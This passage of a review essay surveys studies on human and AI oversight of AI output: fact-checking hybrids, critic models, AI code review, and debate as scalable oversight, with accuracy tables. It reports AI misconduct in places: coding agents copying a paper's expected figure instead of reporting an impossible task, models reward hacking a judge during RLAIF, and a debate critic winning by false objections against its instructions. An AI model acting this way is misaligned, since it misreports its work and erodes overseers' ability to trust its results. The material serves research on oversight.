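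The cause is also unclear. The teams that used ChatGPT most found slightly more errors than those that used it less, though the difference was not significant. If over-reliance were the cause, they should have found fewer. In later focus groups, members of AI-assisted teams said they had used ChatGPT for small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and had done the important thinking themselves. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that researchers without AI may have tried harder, since everyone knew which group they were in and some had their professional pride at stake.

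### What newer AI agents can check

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o between February and November 2024, when ChatGPT often failed to run other people's code. Newer agents have much less trouble with this. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave two coding agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. Without human help, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% right, and Codex with GPT-5.3 got 62.1%. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents had to rebuild analyses without the original code, and the best reproduced more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors exactly.

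Ten of the tasks set by Alizadeh and colleagues were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report this. Both agents, Claude Code and Codex, did so every time. When the researchers also gave them the published paper, their overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5% and 65.4% respectively, but their accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 63.3% and 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not calculate it. Ten tasks are a small sample, but the problem is serious for reviewers, because a check that only repeats the paper's claim is of little use to them.

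Reproducing a result is also easier than finding an error in it, because faulty code can reproduce a faulty result perfectly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes AI verifiers that caught nearly all planted failures in running code when they had the execution logs, but caught fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. In *ReproRepo* (2026), agents that read papers and code without running anything often struggled to locate errors exactly. The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published theory papers that each had a known error. No model found a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026).

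Human reviewers also miss many errors, though. In the controlled trials that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* covers, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in manuscripts. Many reviewers also never look at the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed AI reviews of published papers were impressed that the AI had looked at the code, and one wrote that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code". An AI that misses many errors can still be useful when no one would otherwise check.

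### Sending doubtful answers to people

When a reviewer has many short answers to check, an AI can check some of them alone. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues used hybridization this way, as did the best design in the later experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. This approach depends on the AI being able to identify the cases it might misjudge.

Jain and colleagues measured their AI's confidence by having it check each sentence 50 times. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a search engine. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. The only verdicts were accurate and inaccurate, so confidence ranged from 50% to 100%. People decided the 280 of 1,918 sentences (14.6%) where confidence was 62% or lower.

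The gain over the AI alone is

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them).

People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the doubtful sentences, so accuracy rose by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. This can work with an AI that is better overall only if people's accuracy falls less than the AI's on the cases where the AI is unsure. The true gain may be a little smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

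### Evidence with and without a verdict

The people who receive the doubtful cases could still have the AI's help. This is a hard test for the AI, because it is less accurate than they are on these sentences. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with none, using about 72 different people for each. The fullest version showed the AI's search results, the quotations it chose as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdict and its confidence. Other versions left some of these out. A version modelled on debate showed one argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate".

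The table covers the 280 doubtful sentences. Figures marked ≈ are estimates from the paper's regression results and overall averages.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | ≈72% | ≈64% | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict and confidence | ≈77% | ≈53% | ≈68% |
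| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | ≈45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | ≈46% | ≈69% |
| Two opposing cases | ≈69% | ≈59% | 64.9% |

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence reduced w, the share of sentences they got wrong when the AI was right, from 29% unaided to 14%. But it raised m, the share of the AI's wrong answers that they let through, from 38% to about 55%. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

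Search results and evidence without a verdict were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no visible harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. People who see only the evidence can then reach the right conclusion, but also seeing a verdict may lead them to adopt the AI's mistake.

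The results don't clearly separate harmful help from harmless help. When the AI was wrong, people shown a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict were also less accurate than unaided people, at an estimated 53% to 57%. None of these drops was statistically significant, but the largest came close and was about the same size as the drop for a verdict with confidence, which just reached significance. The overall benefit of evidence (p = 0.023) could also be due to chance, because it was one of nine comparisons with unaided people.

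People took longer with every form of help than without any, so the harm isn't simply a result of people making less effort when they have help. Paying for accuracy did not remove the harm. When raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who were offered the same bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than the unaided raters.

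### Help that became harmful with practice

In a further round, Jain and colleagues collected enough ratings made with search results and evidence to take majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised the accuracy of hybridization from 89.3% to 91.3%. Part of that improvement probably came from practice, because anyone from the earlier experiments could take part again.

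A final set of experiments supports that suspicion. By then, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first experiment. Hybridization was 90.3% accurate with unaided raters and 90.5% accurate with raters who saw the evidence, so the evidence no longer made a clear difference.

The fullest version of the help now lowered people's accuracy on the doubtful sentences, from 74.1% without help to 70.0% with it (p = 0.004), though they were still more accurate than the AI on those sentences. The AI had not changed, but the people were now more skilled, so they had more accuracy to lose by following it. An organisation that tested the assistant on new staff could therefore conclude that it was harmless and keep using it after it had begun to mislead them.

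### Small gains on a wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) applied similar methods to 1,886 questions from nine datasets. Some questions tested scientific knowledge or understanding of long documents, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. At least three people recruited online also answered each question without the researchers' AI help, though they could use the internet and other AI tools.

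On the 952 questions in the main test, the answer chosen by the majority of people was right 49.9% of the time, and the AI was right 68.9% of the time. The best form of hybridization scored 69.3%, or about four more right answers than the AI alone. This difference is far too small for the study to detect reliably.

One reason for the small gain is that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have added only about nine points. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. It was useless on the suspicious transcripts, scoring about 0.5 on the measure that Li and Steyvers call metacognitive sensitivity. Yet these were among the tasks where people could help most. In one dataset, people were right on 83.3% of transcripts and the AI on 81.7%. People tended to notice social manipulation, such as an assistant trying to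 get a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links.

The researchers also tested two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI was least confident. Some people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Others used subtask delegation, in which the AI split the question into about nine parts, people answered the parts it was unsure about, and the AI combined the results.

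| | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without this help | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People who saw two likely answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The AI alone was right on 37.7% of these questions, about the same as people who saw its two most likely answers. About two-thirds of these people's improvement came on questions the AI got right, and only that part was statistically significant. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions in 61% of their responses. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but accuracy on those questions did not fall, so the finding is better described as a missed chance to improve. In the study by Shi and colleagues, by contrast, seeing three candidate answers was associated with more errors on items the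 model got wrong.

Subtask delegation did not improve overall accuracy, although the paper's introduction describes it as a success. It helped with questions that divide naturally into separate searches or facts, but it gave the wrong answer on all 17 suspicious transcripts. The AI had divided up the content of the conversation, for example into questions about gardening advice, and did not include a subtask on whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Even good answers to the subtasks therefore did not address that question.

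All the raters were laypeople, and some of the questions would challenge an expert. With specialists, hybridization might have gained more.

### Critics that find faults and invent them

An AI can also help a reviewer by criticising the work instead of giving its own verdict. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training models to criticise summaries. The criticism helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, which looked for bugs in AI-written code.

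Jain and colleagues point out that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. However, people working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

This matters because a critic that lists more faults also tends to invent more. Let d be the share of wrong answers in which the critic finds the fault, and f the share of right answers in which it invents one. If the reviewer accepts all its criticism, and accepting an invented fault turns a right answer into a wrong one, then

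final error = e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f.

Suppose a cautious critic finds 60% of faults and wrongly reports a fault in 2% of correct answers, while a thorough critic finds 80% but does so in 10%.

| AI answers that are wrong | Final error with the cautious critic | Final error with the thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17.2% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 11.0% |

The thorough critic is better than the more cautious one when the AI is wrong more than about 29% of the time. Once the AI is wrong only 10% of the time, the thorough critic makes the final answers worse than having no critic, because there are more right answers for it to wrongly find fault with. A critic that works well with one model may therefore need to be more cautious with a better one.

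If the reviewer correctly dismisses 80% of the thorough critic's invented faults and wrongly dismisses 10% of its real ones, the final error at the 10% level falls from 11.0% to 4.6%. The human in a CriticGPT team can therefore be valuable for rejecting invented bugs, even if they find no extra real ones. In programming, an invented bug may also do less harm than the formula assumes, because checking it may only waste time.

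### Code reviewers with an AI reviewer

Many software teams already use AI critics, which may review a change to a program before a colleague does. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs, sometimes starting from an AI-written review. With the AI review, they found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. They were no faster or more confident.

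The developers agreed with most of the problems the AI raised, but they concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned instead of searching for problems elsewhere. A list of small faults can therefore narrow a search even when every item is correct. This may also be why the research teams using ChatGPT found fewer major errors and, if anything, more minor ones. The code experiment did not show that developers found fewer serious bugs with the AI's help, but it had so few developers that it could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

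Developers may prefer AI assistance that narrows their search. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers could start with an AI review or ask the AI questions as they worked. They generally preferred to start with the AI review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The trial studied developers' preferences, so it can't show which option catches more bugs.

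In everyday use, AI reviewers do not seem to make people stop commenting. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that human comments per change did not fall significantly after a review bot was introduced. Changes took longer to complete, possibly because developers were fixing problems the bot raised. Most surveyed developers saw a minor improvement in code quality. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that developers acted on many automated comments but found others faulty or irrelevant.

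These studies predate the coding agents that now write whole programs. No controlled experiment appears to have tested how an AI reviewer affects people checking AI-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) comes closest. It tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed code with planted faults, and labelled some passages as AI-generated for some participants but not for others. The label did not change how closely participants examined the code, but they spent more time on it when it was labelled. This is mildly reassuring evidence that the label does not make people careless, but the participants had no AI reviewer to rely on.

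An AI reviewer may also miss the same bugs as the AI that wrote the code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that made the same errors so often that it was worth only about two independent votes. A developer who treats approval by several AI reviewers as several independent checks would make the same mistake as the radiologists who counted one X-ray twice.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined open-source AI projects on GitHub and found that human review became rarer as signs of automation increased. For the most automated developers, whom it calls "fleet operators", the share of changes reviewed by another person fell below 30%. But comments per line of code also declined on changes with no detected AI use, so AI-written code cannot be the only reason for the decline in review.

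In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they often worried that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. The developers had useful strategies for the other severe problems they reported, such as imprecise or badly presented comments, but none for over-reliance.

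## Human judges watching AI systems debate

A person who can't tell whether an AI's criticism is sound could let another AI answer it. Debate extends this idea by having two AIs argue for opposing answers while a judge decides which is right. In two experiments, people judged disputed or unfamiliar claims more accurately after a debate. Accuracy did not improve after consultancy, the usual baseline, in which a single AI argues for one answer that may be right or wrong. Debate has helped some AI judges and misled others.

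### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to expose

People can train an AI on a task they can't do themselves, as long as they recognise a good result when they see it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for tasks where people can't do even that, because an answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw. Its criticism might also be wrong, so the first AI can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point that a person can judge.

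In the debate game, two AIs see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information as the winner, and the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an AI's best strategy is to tell the truth, so training AIs to win debates should make them honest. After training, they can answer questions without debating.

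Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One AI answers Alaska and the other Bali, and an AI that changes its answer during the debate loses. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first AI says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, instead of comparing everything about Alaska and Bali.

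A mathematical example shows how little the judge may have to check. An AI states how many of the first 2²⁰ numbers (about a million) are prime, and how many of those primes fall in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opposing AI says which. The first AI then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits only one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

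In complexity theory terms, a judge with limited time can check solutions that an AI presents to problems in the class NP. If both sides play perfectly, a debate lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is a much larger class.

Perfect play is a strong assumption. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory lets the honest side work through exponentially many steps. They designed debates that the honest side can win in a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side takes exponentially more. But no proof can show that people will judge the last point correctly. The judge in Irving and colleagues' original experiment was a simple image classifier, not a person. Two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to the classifier, and with six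 pixels this raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### One session of debate and one of consultancy

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. In a debate session, the judge first said whether the claim was true and how confident they were. One copy of GPT-4o then argued that it was true and another that it was false, both citing sources. The judge could question either copy. After three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict, a confidence rating and written reasons.

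A consultancy session began the same way, but only one copy of GPT-4o took part. The researchers assigned it a side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer in about half the sessions. It made its case, answered the judge's questions and presented its final evidence.

Consultancy simulates an AI that argues well but can't be trusted. It is an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will be right only half the time. Open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it chooses, is a harder baseline. If the AI chooses correctly 75% of the time, a judge who always accepts its answer will also be right 75% of the time. Debate can therefore produce more accurate judgments than ordinary consultancy but less accurate ones than always accepting the AI's own choice.

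In the experiments of 2022 to 2024, the results depended heavily on whether the judge could see the evidence. The first experiments used one or two turns of debate about long stories and did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes. That paper's own experiment used human debaters and let the judge see only the passages of the story that they quoted. Debate outperformed consultancy in that experiment. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar set-up with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question. Some of that gain probably came from the quotations, which gave judges evidence they otherwise lacked. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they were not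 consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered directly, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes.

### Judges who knew the AI was usually right

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. A judge who knows that an AI is usually right starts with a belief about the answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of assistance on such judges, with a form of open consultancy as the baseline.

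In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they chose between two answers, asked a 2023 OpenAI chatbot about it and could then change their choice. The chatbot answered three of the four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, much like a one-turn debate.

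| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People after questioning the chatbot | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and questioning the chatbot | 73% |
| The chatbot alone | 75% |

Reading both arguments made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but it made people more accurate on the questions that the chatbot got wrong (p < 0.001), with no visible loss of accuracy on the others. In the error formula, m fell without a clear rise in w. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and each person saw only one question that the chatbot got wrong, so the comparison needs repeating.

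People gave the right answer 72 times when the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these cases, they had got the chatbot to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. In another 20, the chatbot had supported the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may fail against an AI that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

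The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions, using GPT-4's written answer and about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received a list of points that GPT-4 suggested researching. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias would produce this result, but so would a lack of expertise, if people found nothing that helped them tell a wrong answer from a right one.

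Recchia and colleagues also re-analysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people alone. On factual questions, people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Much of the benefit may have come from people who answered when they knew the answer and copied the chatbot when they didn't. This informal hybridization helps less as AI systems learn the facts that people used to supply.

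### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose 68 judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. The judges took part in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while their accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The overall result for consultancy is flat because two large effects offset each other. The last two rows of this table combine the paper's separate figures for consultants who agreed with the judge's first answer and those who disagreed.

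| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 60.9% | 37.4% |

The consultants were very persuasive on either side, and debate won the comparison because they were wrong in half of the sessions. If judges responded in the same way to a consultant that was right with probability q, their accuracy would be

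83.9% × q + 37.4% × (1 − q).

Judges would be as accurate with consultancy as with debate (70.1%) if the AI consultant argued for the correct answer about 70% of the time. With an honest AI that was right 90% of the time, consultancy would give about 79% accuracy. Debate is more useful for protecting against an AI that may argue for something false than for getting the most from a reliable one.

Debate helped both groups of judges about equally. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% among those with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among the sceptics. The 15.2% improvement for mainstream judges in the paper's abstract is the gap between debate and consultancy, not the gain from debate alone. About half of that gap arose because consultancy made these judges less accurate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their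 debates.

Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy than consultancy did. The average squared error of their stated probabilities was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always answering "50%".

### A larger group, with one debate each

For an experiment published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online and divided them among five versions. Each person took part in only one session. The claims concerned scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

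People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. A third group's final question was about a related point that the debate had not covered. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests they had learned something about the topic, but this is not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

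The evidence is weaker than the total of 507 suggests. Judging by the percentages, the main debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80. The debate group's accuracy also began below 50%, so it would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only made everyone guess. After the sessions, the two groups' accuracy differed by 8.9 points. With groups of this size, the standard error of that difference is about 7.6 points, so chance could explain it. The result agrees with that of Rahman and colleagues, but it would not be convincing alone.

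Even after a debate, people were far less accurate on these claims than GPT-5.2, which was correct about 85% of the time without seeing one. They could have done much better by copying its answers. An overseer may not be able to do that, because scalable oversight is meant to find out whether an AI deserves such trust.

An overseer could also use the judges' confidence. Carro and colleagues pooled the main debate group with people who read a debate and then discussed it. After reading, 61.3% were right. Of the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight given to the more confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate didn't improve accuracy further.

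These debates lasted three turns for each side. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, an argument for each answer, without replies, did not help the fact-checkers, and the short debates of 2022 did not help judges either. Replies may therefore matter to human judges, although the tasks differed in many other ways. Questioning the debaters seems less important, because Carro and colleagues' judges only read a transcript.

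### When the judge is an AI

People can't judge every answer an AI gives during training, so developers would often need an AI to do it. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges. The table gives the results for five of these judges when the researchers assigned them no prior belief.

| AI judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
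| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. Most of these judges started with far higher accuracy than people did, so a debate had less room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate did not protect this model from misleading arguments.

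Adding judges did not reliably help. Carro and colleagues gave some judges true beliefs and others false ones, then let them discuss the debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model probably share weaknesses that different models do not.

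Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was open consultancy, so no model had to defend an answer it would have rejected.

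The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For wrong solutions, F1 combines the share of the judge's rejections that were justified with the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent figure for right solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. For a sample of correct verdicts, the table also shows how often judges worked through the problem themselves.

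| Debater and judge | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs, though the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The judges in these pairs approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The last two pairs showed no significant change.

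In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. With a critic present, the judge scored within three points of the critic. The possible gain was therefore roughly the critic's score minus the judge's score alone. In the other two pairs that difference was close to zero, so the judge had little to gain.

Their judges nevertheless checked less after seeing a criticism, and summarised it instead of testing it. When shown only the solution and one criticism, gpt-oss checked just 16% of its verdicts and the small Qwen model 25%. This looks like effort crowd-out in an AI, though it did no measurable harm here because the critic was about as accurate as the judge. A judge that had stopped checking would have little protection against a less accurate critic.

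Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In every pair, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable ones.

A single round of criticism gave nearly all the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, the judges in the first three pairs reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain on the programming problems, so the improvement came from independent criticism and not simply from more text.

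### Whether more persuasive debaters help

Khan and colleagues made their AI debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model expected to convince the judge. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess. Each debater had a rating R for arguing the right answer and a rating W for arguing the wrong one. If two copies of the same AI debate each other, the right side wins with probability

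1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − W)/400)).

A gap of 100 points between R and W gives the right side a 64% chance of winning, and a gap of 200 gives it 76%. Raising both ratings equally doesn't change these chances, so greater persuasive skill helps the judge only if it raises R more than W. In these experiments, the more persuasive debaters had a wider gap, and the judges who watched them were more accurate.

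Consultancy had the opposite result. The judge's accuracy is the average of how often the judge believes consultants who argue for the right answer and how often the judge rejects those who argue for the wrong one. As consultants became more persuasive, they improved more when arguing for wrong answers, so the judge's accuracy fell. A judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time.

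The judge's gullibility could have caused this contrast. The AI judge in the earlier work believed consultants about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge and trained its debaters against copies of themselves. Debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. In both studies, however, the judge saw the story only through quotations, which may have favoured the side the text supported.

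True arguments may lose some of their advantage over false ones as AI becomes more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes conversations in which AI systems were more persuasive than people overall, but arguing for the truth helped them less than it helped people. When listeners had little confidence in their own answer, false arguments persuaded them as well as true ones did. False arguments were less persuasive only when listeners were already confident of the truth. These conversations were one-sided, like consultancy, so they do not test whether an opposing debater would restore the truth's advantage. But they suggest that a judge without firm knowledge of the subject depends heavily on that opponent.

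### Training an AI by debate

Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge make a single decision, but debate was originally proposed as a way to train AIs. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used it that way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge scores a model's answers and the model learns to score higher. The model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Training on human approval carries the same risk.

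The model solved maths problems, and a weaker, fixed model judged its solutions. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, and the judge read both the solution and the critique. If a share r of the judge's votes accepted the solution, the solver earned a reward of r and the critic earned 1 − r. In these two versions, the judge never saw the correct answers, and the researchers used them only to measure accuracy. A third version rewarded the model for matching the correct answers, which gave an approximate upper limit on accuracy.

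| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy reached |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who reads the solution and a criticism | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. The two-point gain is based on only three baseline runs and four debate runs, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation overstates how certain the gain is.

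The larger difference appeared later in training. In the baseline, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the judge became worse at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that keeps the model accurate even if they train for too long.

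Further rounds helped when the judge was weaker. When the researchers limited the judge's ability to reason, letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level debate achieved with the normal judge. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, which is similar to what Elasky and colleagues found.

The critic could exploit the judge too. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward whenever the judge rejected one, and in training it learned to pursue the reward instead of following the instructions. Without restrictions, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's biases. The restrictions that prevented this also left it less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will usually lead to such exploitation unless developers act to prevent it.

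To be good at its job, the critic needed more than the ability to tell whether a solution was correct. It learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers used the correct answers to reward it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict.

A judge's verdicts can get worse while the model trained on them gets better. In another experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic learned to win by raising false objections, yet the solver's answers became more accurate. That might be acceptable if developers want only a better solver, but it would be dangerous if they also rely on the judge's verdicts.

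It is unclear how much a stronger critic adds. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with fewer resources by generating many solutions to each problem and selecting those that a weak judge rated highest. On programming problems, this lowered accuracy when the judge saw only the solutions. Adding a critic restored most of the lost accuracy, but selecting the most damaging criticism instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. On visual puzzles, selecting solutions by the judge's rating raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. The test used only 28 problems of three kinds, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from better criticism.

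All of these training experiments used problems whose answers the researchers could check. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjects without such answers. Their judge and debaters were also similar models, so a person supervising a much more capable AI might fail in different ways.

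## What the cases share and how to build oversight in several stages

In all eight cases, a change at one stage altered what a later stage received or did. But the researchers made different comparisons, and the final outcome did not always get worse.

| Case | What improved | Comparison | Did the final outcome fall? | Likely mechanism | Main counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | AI accuracy, from 75% to 85% | Weaker AI | Perhaps: lower combined score, no clear change in correct decisions | Effort crowd-out | More informative probabilities helped fact-checkers |
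| Users of an updated AI | AI accuracy, from 80% to 85% | Weaker AI | Yes, if the new version failed in unfamiliar places | Outdated knowledge of where the AI fails | Compatible updates helped |
| Radiologists | AI predictions added to X-rays | People alone | Not on average, but yes when the AI was uncertain | Counting shared evidence twice | Breast screening with AI found more cancers |
| Product teams | AI help added while choosing ideas | Forgone gain | No, but teams gained less than with earlier help | New ideas arrived after the screen | Late help still improved each team's best proposal |
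| Innovation screeners | Reasons added to AI verdicts | Forgone gain | No overall gain, and more good proposals rejected | Coherent reasons passed for correct ones | Explanations helped with law school test questions |
| Employers | Applicants' letters and pitches | People alone | Less certainty about applicants, but no measured fall in the quality of hires | Polish hid differences in ability | Reports from AI interviews improved shortlists |
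| Research reviewers | ChatGPT added | People alone | Yes, teams found fewer major errors | Unclear, perhaps less effort or a narrower search | Evidence without a verdict helped new fact-checkers |
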